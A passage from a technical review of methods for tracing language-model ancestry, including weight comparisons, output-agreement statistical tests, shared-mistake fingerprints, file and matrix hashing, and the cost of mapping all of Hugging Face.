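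The last model, AlphaMonarch-7B, descends from Monarch-7B alone. When the candidates were Monarch-7B and two unrelated decoys, the program assigned 100% to Monarch-7B and correctly reported a single parent. When the list contained earlier ancestors but not Monarch-7B, the program split the proportions among them, with 44% going to one grandparent. It did not report a merge, but someone who looked only at the proportions could have mistaken them for a merge recipe.

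The six-model example shows why this happens. If C is missing from the candidates for E, the best fit is half A and half B. C consists mostly of what it inherited from A, so the fit assigns C's share to A. The proportions reasonably describe E's ancestry, but nobody used A to make the merge.

The method therefore needs a nearly complete list of candidates. modelDNA doesn't yet suggest candidates, and its ordinary scan flags a possible merge only if the model matches two different families. Most merges combine relatives, so the scan will usually miss them. The program also rejects merges that change the number of layers.

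### Using a third model to find the direction

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell which model in a parent-child pair is the parent without using dates. The method compares the pair with a third model from the same family, called a witness. From each model in the pair, it computes the cosine between the change to the other model and the change to the witness. It takes the model with the lower cosine to be the parent.

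The method relies on a parent's children lying in different directions from it. From a child, the parent and the siblings lie in roughly the same direction, because reaching a sibling means first undoing the child's own training. In the six-model example, with A and B as the pair and C as the witness, the cosine is 0 at A and 0.66 at B, so the method correctly chooses A as the parent.

Li and colleagues show when this works. If u is the child's change from the parent, v is the witness's change and ρ is the cosine between them, the method is right when

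ρ < ‖u‖ / (2‖v‖)

Geometrically, the three models form a triangle, and in any triangle a wider angle faces a longer side. Choosing the model with the lower cosine, which has the wider angle, therefore means choosing the one closer to the witness. The program averages the cosines over many matrices, however, so it can sometimes disagree with a plain comparison of distances.

The main test used 176 language models from 16 families, each with one base and several fine-tunes. The researchers compared two versions of their method with older rules. One version uses all the weights in the main matrices, and the other uses only the 16 strongest directions of change in each matrix.

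| Method | Correct root of a family | Correct parent in a known parent-child pair |
|---|---|---|
| Witness Overlap, all weights | 93.8% | 95.3% |
| Witness Overlap, strongest directions | 100% | 93.5% |
| Model with the smallest average distance to the others | 81.3% | not tested |
| Model with the smaller weights overall (from Neural Phylogeny) | 18.8% | 76.9% |
| MoTHer | 18.8% | 74.4% |

The figures for parent-child pairs come from a single witness, and chance accuracy is 50%. Averaging over all available witnesses raised the accuracy of the two versions to 99.4% and 100%. MoTHer's kurtosis rule was 53.3% accurate, little better than chance, on models trained with reinforcement learning or similar methods.

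Recognizing a parent-child pair in the first place proved harder. Li and colleagues' method distinguished such pairs from sibling pairs with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of pair. A base model with 10 fine-tunes has 10 parent-child pairs but 45 sibling pairs. If the method is right 82.4% of the time on both kinds, it will identify about eight of the parent-child pairs and mislabel about eight sibling pairs as parent-child.

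The method failed in 73 of 1,542 combinations of parent, child and witness, and all 73 broke the condition above. In some of these failures, the child had barely changed from its parent. For example, some witnesses had moved more than 100,000 times as far as one fine-tune of the small model SmolLM2-135M.

Other failures may reflect errors in the declared parents, which the researchers used as the correct answers. Three models from different users counted as direct fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but their changes from it had pairwise cosines of at least 0.9999. Separate training runs would be unlikely to agree so closely. More likely, all three models descend from the same intermediate model, perhaps Alibaba's chat version, and their uploaders named an earlier ancestor as the parent.

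A more general weakness is that nearly all the families in the test consisted of a base and its declared direct children. The base of such a family is in the middle, so a method that looks for the most central model will usually find it. The method can fail in deeper families. If the witness for A and B is D, a descendant of B, the cosine is 0.92 at A and −0.37 at B, and the method wrongly chooses B as the parent. Li and colleagues correctly ordered five chains of three successive fine-tunes, but they told the program which model was the base. They say they have not tested the reconstruction of more complex families.

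Merges and quantized copies caused fewer problems. With one witness, the method placed merges of two siblings below their common root in about 96% to 97% of cases, though it can't identify which siblings were merged. It also found the root in all three families whose models the researchers had quantized to eight bits.

A model's behavior can also provide evidence of which model is the parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes experiments in which a child inherited its parent's close fit to the parent's training examples. A parent has no such fit to examples that only its child has seen. Two methods, TRACE-Set and TRACE-Edge, use the probabilities that models assign to given texts to reconstruct whole trees, including the models between the root and the leaves, without access to weights.

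## What comparing outputs shows about descent

Anyone who can send prompts to two models can compare their answers, even if the weights of one are secret or disguised by reordered neurons. It is hard to decide how much agreement suggests descent, because unrelated language models often continue a sentence with the same word.

### Agreement beyond that of unrelated models

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. They give a suspect model and a possible ancestor the same T prompts and record the first token (a word or part of a word) that each model considers most likely. The agreement between the two models is

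μ = (number of prompts with the same first token) / T

The prompts are unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". They have no obvious ending, because almost any model would complete a phrase that had one in the same way.

No fixed value of μ indicates descent. Among the study's base models with fewer than a billion weights, two models agreed on 33% of prompts on average, but GPT-2 large and GPT-2 medium, two sizes of the same OpenAI model, agreed on 64%. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also measure the suspect's agreement with several control models, which should resemble the candidate in purpose and ability but cannot be the suspect's ancestors.

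For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the candidate no more often than with that control. A z-test measures how far the data depart from this. In its usual form,

z = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(2p(1 − p) / T)

where μ₁ is the agreement with the candidate, μ₂ the agreement with the control, and p the average of the two. The candidate has to beat every control. With m controls, the smallest of the resulting probabilities must be at most 0.05/m, the next at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. This correction, the Holm-Bonferroni method, allows for the fact that many comparisons give chance more opportunities.

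Suppose B, the fine-tune of A in the six-model example, had no declared parent. A tester compares it with A and with three unrelated controls, G, H and J.

| Compared with B | Agreement | Matches in 500 prompts | Matches in 3,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the candidate | 52% | 260 | 1,560 |
| G, a control | 48% | 240 | 1,440 |
| H, a control | 36% | 180 | 1,080 |
| J, a control | 33% | 165 | 990 |

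With 500 prompts, A's lead over G gives z = 1.26. A lead that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time, so the test is inconclusive. With 3,000 prompts and the same percentages, z is 3.10 and the probability is 0.1%. H and J are far behind in both cases, so the result is now that B derives from A. The formula assumes that the two counts come from separate sets of prompts, but they come from the same set, and models tend to agree on the easy prompts. This probably makes the test slightly too conservative.

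Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on two collections from Hugging Face, with labels based largely on declared parents. One has 10 base models with one to four billion weights and 100 fine-tunes of them. The other has 57 smaller base models, 383 derivatives and 148 models with no known relatives. For each suspect, the program found the closest base model and reported it as the ancestor if it was significantly closer than all the others. In this table, precision is the share of reported ancestors that were right, and recall is the share of derivatives whose ancestor the program found.

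| Prompts | Larger models: precision | Larger models: recall | Smaller models: precision | Smaller models: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90% to 95% and recall 80% to 90%. More prompts improve recall but lower precision, which is unusual for a statistical test. Precision falls because the 5% limit covers only errors caused by chance in the choice of prompts. If a candidate resembles the suspect more than the controls do for a reason other than descent, adding prompts makes the test more likely to report descent wrongly.

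Precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four chosen at random, it fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which include models specialized for fields such as medicine and programming. If the suspect writes code and the controls do not, any other coding model will look like a relative.

Li and colleagues ran the same test on the language models they had collected for their study of direction. On 160 true pairs and 2,400 false ones, it had a precision of 99.32% and a recall of 91.25%, which works out to 146 derivatives found and one false match. Because agreement, like distance between weights, is symmetric, the user has to decide which models count as possible ancestors. If the tester in the example had entered C, B's sibling, as the candidate instead of A, C would probably also have agreed with B more than G, H and J did, and the test would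 have reported C as B's ancestor.

### Several ancestors among the candidates

A test that reports only the closest candidate misses ancestors when a model comes from a long chain or a merge. D, the quantized copy of B, has two ancestors, B and A. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure that returns a set of ancestors, which may be empty.

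Suppose D agrees with B on 85% of prompts, with A on 52%, and with each of G, H and J on about 35%. The program starts from the null hypothesis that all five candidates are equally similar to D. It shuffles the candidates' results for each prompt, which removes any systematic advantage, and recalculates how far the best candidate stands out. It does this 1,000 times. If at most 5% of the shuffles produce a candidate that stands out as much as B does in the unshuffled results, the program adds B to the set of ancestors and repeats the test on the other four. It adds A next. The remaining candidates, G, H and J, don't differ significantly, so the program stops and returns B and A.

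Qiu and colleagues prove that, as the number of prompts grows, the set will contain all the true ancestors among the candidates with a probability of at least 95%, or another level the user chooses. This guarantee limits omissions but not false inclusions, so a program that always returned every candidate would also satisfy it. They also prove that if every ancestor is closer to the target than every other candidate by some minimum gap, the probability that the set is exactly right approaches 1.

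The 95% guarantee depends on the strong assumption that all true ancestors have the same expected distance from the target, because the proof defines "true ancestors" as the candidates for which that distance is smallest. In the example, only B fits this definition, so the proof does not cover A, although A is an ancestor in the ordinary sense. The researchers' measurements show that similarity declines with each generation, so the assumption normally fails for chains, which are one of the main reasons for wanting a set.

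The procedure should stop once only unrelated models remain, but its stopping rule tests whether the remaining models are equally similar to the target, and unrelated models seldom are. The main experiments used 100,000 prompts, enough that even a difference of one percentage point would usually be statistically significant. The returned sets stayed small anyway, and it is unclear why.

The experiments used 455 models with up to about three billion weights each. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the program found both in 96% of cases, and its sets contained 2.1 models on average. However, the other candidates were unrelated models chosen at random. A candidate list drawn from a hub would include siblings, which may well be closer to the target than a grandparent is.

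They also suggest using a high p-value as evidence that a model does not derive from any of the candidates. This is weak evidence of independence, because a high p-value can also mean that the tester used too few prompts or that the model has changed too much for its origin to show.

### How finely outputs separate families

Some tests that take much less computation also find traces of ancestry. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, put ten trivial requests to 165 models in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, usually 30 times each. The requests included naming a random number, a favorite color and a random city. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. When Bruckner asked for a number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, and Qwen3-Max chose 42 every time.

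Bruckner compares two models by calculating the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their answers to each request and averaging the results. The divergence is 0 if two models give the same answers equally often and 1 if their answers never overlap. If one model always answers "heads" to a coin flip and another does so half the time, it is 0.31. Across all requests, the median was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between different models.

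Assigning each model to the family of its nearest neighbor gave the right family for 59.5% of 163 models, compared with 18.4% by chance. Accuracy rises to about 66% without the 17 models in a catch-all group of unrelated companies, where a correct answer means little. Accuracy also varied widely by family. The method correctly placed 10 of the 12 GLM models and put no other models in that family. It correctly placed only 7 of the 12 Llama models, and half of the models it assigned to Qwen belonged to other families.

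Models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini are families in a loose sense. Their developers do not publish the weights, so outsiders cannot check whether one version descends from another or the company trained each from scratch.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests for descent by comparing models' mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Correct answers are weaker evidence of ancestry than shared, unusual mistakes because many models know the correct answer. From 3,000 exam questions, the method selects 40 that the source model consistently gets wrong in the same way, even when the order of the options changes, and that an unrelated model does not often get wrong in that way. The score is the share of the source's wrong answers that the suspect model repeats.

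One illustration used Qwen2.5-7B as the source. On 40 random questions, its chat version gave the same answer as the source 32 times, and Qwen3-1.7B, from a later Alibaba series, did so 21 times. On the 40 selected questions, the chat version matched the source 39 times and Qwen3-1.7B only 10.

The main test used 56 public models in seven groups, each consisting of a base model and its descendants. Three groups were Qwen models of different sizes or generations, and Zhang and colleagues counted these groups as unrelated to one another. Pairs that span two Qwen groups are hard cases because the same company made the base models in similar ways. In the 770 comparisons, a randomly chosen related pair scored higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair 96.7% of the time. With the threshold set to accept at most 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma found 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%).

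Zhang and colleagues also ran the first-token method of Nikolić and colleagues on these pairs. It scored 55.6% on the same measure, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The low score was mostly due to prompt formatting. Chat models normally receive a prompt inside a template that marks it as a user's message, while base models receive the bare text, and this difference alone can change the next word. When every model received bare text, the score rose to 98.8%, slightly above Stemma's 96.5%, though Stemma still found more related pairs at the strict threshold.

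The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, because Zhang and colleagues used its agreement rate without control models. The formatting problem is also avoidable for models on a public hub, since anyone who downloads a model can leave out the template. It matters more for models behind a commercial interface, which may add a template or hidden instructions to every prompt.

*LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the widest map of the models' behavior, covering 305 models from 153 organizations. Each model answered 600 prompts drawn from six public benchmarks. Another program converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that "holiday" and "vacation" get similar lists. The researchers joined each model's 600 lists and compressed them to 128 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between models.

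A test of whether these distances reflect ancestry used 83 pairs of models with a declared relationship on Hugging Face and 83 random pairs. A classifier trained on 80% of the pairs scored related pairs in the remaining 20% higher than random ones 97.9% to 99.2% of the time, depending on the program that converted the answers. However, each test set had only about 33 pairs, and most random pairs are easy to tell apart from related ones because the models have little in common. Prompts made of random words worked about as well as the benchmark questions, so the method doesn't seem to depend on carefully chosen prompts.

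Wu and colleagues also drew a family tree of the models. It generally places older models before newer ones, but it uses a technique from biology that puts every model at the tip of a branch, as if all were living species. The tree therefore shows no model as another's parent, so it maps similarity rather than lineage. It can still suggest where to look for a model's parent. For example, the model card for Microsoft's Orca-2-13b describes it as a fine-tune of Llama without naming the version, and the model's answers place it among Llama's chat versions.

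### Different causes of the same agreement

If a model X agrees with A much more often than any control does, X's weights may descend from A's. Alternatively, X may have been distilled from A, both developers may have used much of the same training text, or one company may have built both models with the same recipe. The agreement counts could be identical in all these cases, but only descent by weights is recorded as an arrow between A and X in a lineage graph.

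Two of the studies disagree for this reason about whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B are related. Hugging Face records no link between them, but Wu and colleagues' classifier classified them as related, and the researchers list the pair as an undocumented relationship that their method discovered. Zhang and colleagues list the pair as unrelated and would count a match as an error.

Both labels follow from the researchers' definitions. Wu and colleagues define evolution as any change that keeps a model's behavior within a certain distance of the original, explicitly including distillation. Zhang and colleagues require one model to derive from the other or both to derive from the same base. They group distilled models by their weights, so a Mistral model trained on a DeepSeek model's answers counts as a relative of Mistral. Under this narrower definition, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is unlikely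 to be an ancestor of Qwen3-1.7B, since ordinary fine-tuning would have kept all seven billion weights. Shared data and methods at Alibaba explain the similarity more naturally.

Some of the other relationships that Wu and colleagues list are less plausible, such as one between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and a small coding model based on Qwen3-0.6B. They argue that many of their method's apparent false positives come from gaps in Hugging Face's records. That explanation is reasonable for two Qwen models, but for this pair a classifier error seems at least as likely.

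If the controls include other models that A's developer trained on similar data, and X still agrees with A far more than with them, a shared recipe isn't enough to explain the result. Controls can't rule out distillation this way, because a model distilled well from A should resemble A more than it resembles any other model.

Because of the same ambiguity, comparing answers might link a student to its teacher when the student starts from fresh weights, which comparing weights can't do. There is little evidence so far on how often this would work. Thakur and Khoury measured a gain in agreement of 1.4 percentage points after distillation, which would not be significant in the z-test above even with 3,000 prompts. In the map by Wu and colleagues, the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on its own model's answers lie near other Qwen models, so their positions reflect their weights more than their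 teacher.

Later training can also hide real descent. Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B derives from Llama according to its documentation, but in Bruckner's data its answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model. Bruckner attributes this to heavy training after the original model was finished. That training may have included answers written by Qwen models, but the fingerprint cannot show whether it did.

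Bruckner's most striking result is similarly hard to interpret. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was at a distance of 0.141 from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, almost exactly the median for two samples from the same model. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding rather than an accusation. The distance would be expected if the service ran Qwen3 or a light fine-tune of it, but it doesn't establish how the similarity arose. Comparing the weights could settle the question if Writer made them available.

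Even the same model can answer differently when different companies run it. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of services that claimed to offer the same model, and in ten pairs the answers differed more than those of the most similar unrelated models. The distance between Cloudflare's and Parasail's services for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was 0.716. Quantization, different software or an outdated version could contribute to such a gap. Zhang and colleagues say Stemma's score should not be the sole basis for attributing a model, and recommend checking it against documentation, development records and other technical evidence.

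### What each comparison costs

All these methods require running the model, and the number of runs varies enormously.

| Method | Prompts for each new model | Length of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | 3,000, or about 500 selected ones | one token |
| Qiu and colleagues | 100,000 in the main tests | one token |
| Bruckner | usually 1,200 | one word |
| Zhang and colleagues | 160 per possible source, plus calibration | up to 16 tokens |
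| Wu and colleagues | 600 | up to about 1,000 tokens |

Nikolić and colleagues cut the number of prompts from 3,000 to 500 by generating 64 candidates for each prompt they kept and choosing the one on which the base models disagreed most. This reduced the average agreement between base models from 33% to 6%, so each prompt was more informative. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the formal guarantees of the z-test no longer apply because the prompts are not a random sample.

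The tester also has to run the prompts on the possible ancestors and the controls. With 57 base models and 3,000 prompts, that makes 171,000 answers, which the tester can save and reuse for every later suspect. Nikolić and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of queries by dropping unpromising base models early. For the larger models, this cut the average number of prompts per base model from 1,000 to 605, but recall fell from 86% to 63%.

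Stemma is fast for a single pair. Preparing the questions for a source takes about four and a half minutes on one graphics processor, and checking a suspect takes 38 seconds, not counting the time to load the model. But each source has its own 40 questions, each asked in four versions, so checking one suspect against all 14 sources in the study requires 2,240 answers. With the other methods, the tester runs one set of prompts on the suspect and can compare the results with any number of candidate sources.

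Downloading a model from a public hub may be a bigger obstacle than running the prompts. An output test needs the whole model, whereas modelDNA reads only a small part of the weights. The 305 models that Wu and colleagues studied took up about 20 terabytes. Bruckner avoided downloads by paying for answers through OpenRouter, which passes requests to companies that run models. This cost about $0.21 per model but works only for models that a company already offers.

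## What it takes to cover a whole hub

A program can collect the metadata of every model on Hugging Face in about 3,000 requests. To run prompts on every model, it would have to download almost the entire hub. Anyone mapping a whole hub therefore has to start with the evidence that is easiest to collect and save the more demanding tests for models whose ancestry is still unresolved.

### Four stages

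The three kinds of evidence fit together in this order:

1. Collect the metadata of every model, and record the parent wherever the uploader names one.
2. Compare file hashes to find exact copies, and use config.json to list the base models with the same design.
3. For models that still have no place in the graph, download a sample of the weights and compare it with those base models.
4. Run prompts only on disputed models, such as those whose weights someone seems to have disguised.

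Metadata alone leaves most of the hub unmapped. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on compact storage, examined all 2,751,212 model repositories in March 2026 and found usable information about the parent in only 25.8%, so about two million models would go on to the next stage. Popular models were better documented, but 54.3% of the most-downloaded fifth still lacked this information, compared with more than 88% of models below the 40th percentile for downloads.

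A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files almost never do. In the six-model example, matching hashes would show that one of C and F is a copy of the other, without any comparison of weights. Hashing has also covered most of the hub. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) compared the hashes of 5.69 million model files.

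The design in config.json should only narrow the list of candidates, because unrelated models often share the same design. Filtering by size alone removes few candidates. Cisco's search sorts base models into four size classes and keeps those in the suspect model's class and the neighboring classes. For a model with seven billion weights, this rules out only bases with more than 40 billion. Requiring exactly the same shape would remove far more, but it would also remove the true parent of a model like SOLAR, whose developers added layers.

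The metadata stage would not detect a falsely declared parent. A thorough audit would therefore also check the weights of a sample of models with declared parents, which would take only one comparison per link checked.

Comparing models' behavior can't settle every dispute that reaches the last stage. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a test of five models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on the answers of its R1 model. For each one, the test ranked 33 other models by how similar their outputs were to that model's. The true base came first once. The other four times it came second, behind a close relative such as the chat version of the same base. In the one success, the test picked Qwen2.5-Math-7B over the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, where comparing tokenizer and size had led to the wrong model.

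Behavior is also not a good way to sort a hub into families at the start. When Bruckner divided 165 models into 19 groups by their answers, the groups barely matched the documented families, scoring 0.023 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A model's nearest neighbor was much more informative than its group.

The stages differ enormously in how widely researchers have used them.

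| Evidence | Large-scale use so far | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 2.75 million repositories | Lan and colleagues |
| Hashes of whole files | 5.69 million files | Wang and colleagues |
| Settings in config.json | 317,133 language models | Ajibode and colleagues |
| Short summaries of each weight matrix | 2,890 models | Lan and colleagues |
| Sampled neurons | hundreds of models from three families | Horwitz and colleagues |
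| Sampled weights, read without a full download | 55 models | Bin Adil and Aamir |
| Behavior | 1,159 models | Chang and colleagues |

The metadata graph by Wei and colleagues has 685,139 models, more than 12,000 times as many as the 55 in the graph that Bin Adil and Aamir inferred with modelDNA. The metadata graph's links are uploaders' claims, whereas modelDNA's come from measurements. The modelDNA graph has 116 links, but a tree of 55 models would have only 54, so many of the links presumably show that two models are related rather than that one is the other's parent.

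### The cost of reading the weights

Nobody has sampled the weights of a whole hub, but modelDNA's figures allow a rough estimate. It reads 100–300 MB of a model with seven billion weights in about two minutes. At 200 MB each, the 2.9 million models that Hugging Face had in July 2026 would require

- 2.9 million × 200 MB = 580 TB of reading
- 2.9 million × 2 minutes = about 97,000 hours, or 40 days for 100 programs working in parallel

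Each program would need to read only about 1.7 MB a second, which an ordinary home connection is fast enough for. The saved fingerprints, at about 1.5 MB each, would take up 4.4 TB. By comparison, Hugging Face held over 76,000 TB of models and datasets at the end of 2025, according to Lan and colleagues, and that total doubled in the next five months.

The estimate is probably too high for the many small or empty repositories and too low for the largest models. The scan would also take longer if Hugging Face limited the number of requests.

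If 74.2% of the models have no usable declaration, starting with metadata and sampling only those models would still take about 430 TB and 30 days. Choosing models by popularity saves much more. The 1.5% of repositories that account for 99.2% of downloads come to about 43,500 models, which 100 programs could sample in less than 15 hours. That would suit a security team, which mainly cares about models in use, but it would miss most undeclared derivatives.

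A behavioral scan would require downloading far more data. The 305 models whose answers Wu and colleagues mapped took up about 20 TB. At that average size, testing 1% of the hub would mean downloading about 1,900 TB, more than three times as much as sampling the weights of every model. The average model on the hub is probably smaller than theirs, but the models people argue about are often large.

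### Reducing the number of comparisons

Comparing the fingerprints of every pair among n models takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 4.2 trillion for 2.9 million models. At 1,000 comparisons a second, that would take 133 years. Comparing each model only with modelDNA's 37 reference models takes about 107 million comparisons, or 30 hours at the same speed.

The shorter method can find only a model's family, because the 37 reference models are all well-known bases. If D came from B, a fine-tune of A, the method can place D under A but can't identify B as its parent unless B is also a reference model. Finding parents requires comparing models within each family.

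Clustering makes this feasible. If a program first divided the hub into 1,000 equal groups and compared models only within each group, the number of pairs would fall from 4.2 trillion to 4.2 billion. Real families are much less equal in size, and the 170,000 declared derivatives of Qwen alone would produce about 14 billion pairs. Many of those pairs, though, contain models of different sizes and don't need a direct comparison. In modelDNA's graph, only 475 of the 1,485 possible pairs had compatible numbers of layers.

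Sampling reduces the computation each comparison needs. Horwitz and colleagues keep 100 neurons per model and can then chart thousands of models in seconds. If each neuron has 4,096 weights, the sample is about 410,000 numbers, or 0.8 MB at 16 bits each. Their experiments still began with complete downloads, which is why they tested hundreds of models instead of tens of thousands. A program that fetched only the chosen neurons, as modelDNA does with its blocks, would download about 2.4 TB for the whole hub instead of 580 TB. Someone would have to check that such a small sample works across many more families than the three Horwitz and colleagues tested.

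The map also needs updating. At the rates that Rahman and colleagues measured in mid-2025, users would add about 154,000 models and delete 31,000 during a 40-day scan. Horwitz and colleagues note that, with a small modification, their algorithm can process models as they arrive. Sampling the 3,843 new models added each day would take one program about 128 hours, so keeping up would require six programs running in parallel.

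Comparing each day's uploads with every saved fingerprint would still mean 11 billion comparisons. Lan and colleagues avoid most of them with a search index that links similar entries, so that a search can start anywhere and move to closer and closer matches. Search time grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries. For individual weight matrices, the index found the same best match as an exhaustive search 99.86% of the time.

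### Lineage evidence from storage systems

Hugging Face already looks for repeated data to save space. It compares the hashes of whole files and splits files into small chunks to find repeated parts. People building a lineage map could reuse these results with little extra work.

Wang and colleagues found that 1.18 million of the hub's model files, or 21%, were duplicates, and that a third of repositories contained at least one. In a sample they examined more closely, most duplicates came from different users storing the same model. But large models consist of several files, so two repositories may share one file without storing the same model.

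Changing one weight, or even one name in a file's index, gives the whole file a completely different hash. Wang and colleagues therefore hash each weight matrix separately in their system, zLLM (later ZipLLM). In a sample of 1,742 repositories, hashing by matrix identified 11.1% of the data as redundant, compared with 3.8% for hashing whole files.

A shared matrix can be very strong evidence that two models are related. If a developer fine-tunes a model but leaves its embeddings unchanged, parent and child have millions of identical numbers in the same order, which wouldn't happen by chance. A program would have to ignore trivial matches, such as a list of all ones. Matrix hashes could also trace a frankenmerge that nobody has trained further, because its layers are exact copies from different parents.

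Full fine-tuning usually changes every matrix a little, so the hashes no longer match. For these cases, Wang and colleagues use a measure they call bit distance, which is the number of bits that differ between two models divided by the number of weights. A small change in a weight mostly affects its last few bits, while the differences between unrelated weights fall almost evenly across all the bit positions. In the six-model example, with the weights in a common 16-bit format (bfloat16), A differs from its fine-tune B by 2.25 bits per weight and from the unrelated model G by 6.5.

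Wang and colleagues calculated the bit distance between 311 models from the Llama-3, Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, and the models formed clear clusters. With a cutoff of 4 bits, they could correctly tell whether two models belonged to the same family 93.5% of the time. But in their simulations, the expected distance between a fine-tune and its base ranged from 3.5 to 6 bits, so this cutoff would miss some heavily trained descendants. A higher cutoff would group Llama-3 with Llama-3.1, which are only about 4 bits apart.

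Their system already does roughly what the first three stages of the pipeline do. It removes exact copies and reads the configuration file and model card to find the base. When these are incomplete, for example when a card mentions Llama without the version, it uses bit distance. Filtering by shape often leaves fewer than five possible bases. The system then stores the model as differences from the chosen base, which takes much less space than the full weights.

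Lan and colleagues point out that calculating bit distances this way means reading every byte of both models. Their system, TensorDex, reduces each matrix to an 8 KB summary, from which it can estimate how many bits differ between two matrices. Each summary consists of two rows of 1,024 counters. For every bit with the value 1, the program picks one counter in each row and adds or subtracts 1 according to a fixed rule. The more bits two matrices share, the closer their counter values are. The summaries for 2,890 models took up about 6 GB, but those models came from a few large language model families, so the test doesn't show how well the system would handle the rest of the hub.

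A storage system looks for the base that saves the most space, which need not be the parent. In tests of TensorDex, storing five versions of Qwen2.5-3B as differences from the original model saved 29% of the space, while choosing the best available base for each version saved 47%. For four matrices picked at random from the chat version, the best matches were in four different models. A graph of these choices would therefore connect relatives, but its arrows would often join siblings or point from child to parent.

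Hugging Face is in a better position than outsiders to collect this evidence. It receives every file in full when someone uploads a model, so it could compute the summaries then without a separate download. It could also keep them after the owner deletes the model.

### Models that a scan would miss

modelDNA can read the safetensors and GGUF formats, which together made up over 90% of the hub's model storage in 2025, according to Wang and colleagues. The share of repositories is probably lower, since many older models are small and may exist only as PyTorch .bin files. modelDNA can't read those, and it can't unpack weights in the quantized formats GPTQ and AWQ. Bin Adil and Aamir regard both as engineering problems rather than limits of the method.

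Adapters are harder to trace. They made up 22% of the repositories in the zLLM sample but only 0.09% of the data, so reading them takes few resources. But an adapter contains only the added matrices B and A, which a program can't match against the base's own weights W. Two adapters for the same base may not resemble each other either. The map therefore depends on the base's name in adapter_config.json. If the uploader has removed or changed the name, the sizes of the matrices narrow down the possible bases. A tester could then try the adapter on each one, since the adapter should work well only with the right base or a close relative.

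Some models are gated, so each user has to accept the owner's terms, and sometimes wait for approval, before downloading the weights. Outsiders can't see private models, which Wang and colleagues describe as a significant portion of the hub. When a model disappears, only people who have already saved a copy or a fingerprint can compare other models with it.

Metadata maps include image and audio models, but fingerprint catalogs mostly don't. Cisco's catalog covers models for generating, translating and representing text, and modelDNA's 37 bases are language models. Horwitz and colleagues' result for Stable Diffusion 2 shows that weight comparisons can work for image models too, but someone would have to build the catalog. The output tests would need more changes, because they compare words or multiple-choice answers.

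Some readable language models descend from a base that is missing from the catalog, so a "no match" result shouldn't count as coverage. A program could look for such families by comparing unmatched models of the same shape with each other. If several are closely related, they probably share a missing base, which the map could include as an unnamed ancestor until someone identifies it.

### Testing weights and behavior together

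Chang and colleagues ran the main test of both kinds of evidence in their August 2026 study of Nvidia's Nemotron models. They work at Cisco and at VAIL, a company that identifies models by their behavior. They checked whether the Nemotron models with documented Qwen ancestry had more Qwen models among their nearest neighbors than the Nemotron models descended from Llama or from Nvidia's own base models.

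Cisco compared weights using the five weight features in its toolkit. VAIL gave each model the same input and summarized how its raw output scores depended on that input, which requires more access than reading the model's answers. The researchers then divided the average share of Qwen models among the neighbors by Qwen's share of the whole catalog. They call this ratio enrichment, and a value of 1 means that Qwen models are, on average, as common among the neighbors as in the whole catalog.

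| | Cisco (weights) | VAIL (behavior) |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the catalog | 184 | 1,159 |
| Nearest neighbors counted per model | 15 | 100 |
| Nemotron models in the test | 37 | 46 |
| Qwen's share of the catalog | 12.0% | 14.9% |
| Qwen's share of neighbors, for Qwen descendants | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| The same, for Nvidia's own line | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| The same, for Llama descendants | 0.0% | 3.9% |
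| Enrichment for Qwen descendants | 1.74 | 1.89 |

Both methods put the three groups in the expected order. The 95% confidence intervals for the Qwen descendants were 1.46 to 2.02 for weights and 1.53 to 2.24 for behavior, so the enrichment is unlikely to be due to chance. Google's and Meta's models, which have no documented descent from Qwen, showed no enrichment under either method.

The two methods' results differ most for Nvidia's own line of models. By weights, these models have about as many Qwen neighbors as expected from the catalog, but by behavior they have 1.37 times the expected number. Nvidia has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could make its models behave like Qwen without sharing any weights. Chang and colleagues mention this kind of influence as a possibility, but they can't separate it from differences between the catalogs and methods or from chance.

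This agreement between groups doesn't identify any one model's parent. In Cisco's catalog, a Qwen descendant had on average 3.1 Qwen models among its 15 nearest neighbors, compared with the 1.8 expected from the catalog alone. That difference of 1.3 is convincing as an average over 22 models but means very little for a single model. In VAIL's results, the share ranged from 0% to 54% for Qwen descendants and from 1% to 38% for Nvidia's own line, so a model with 25% could easily belong to either group.

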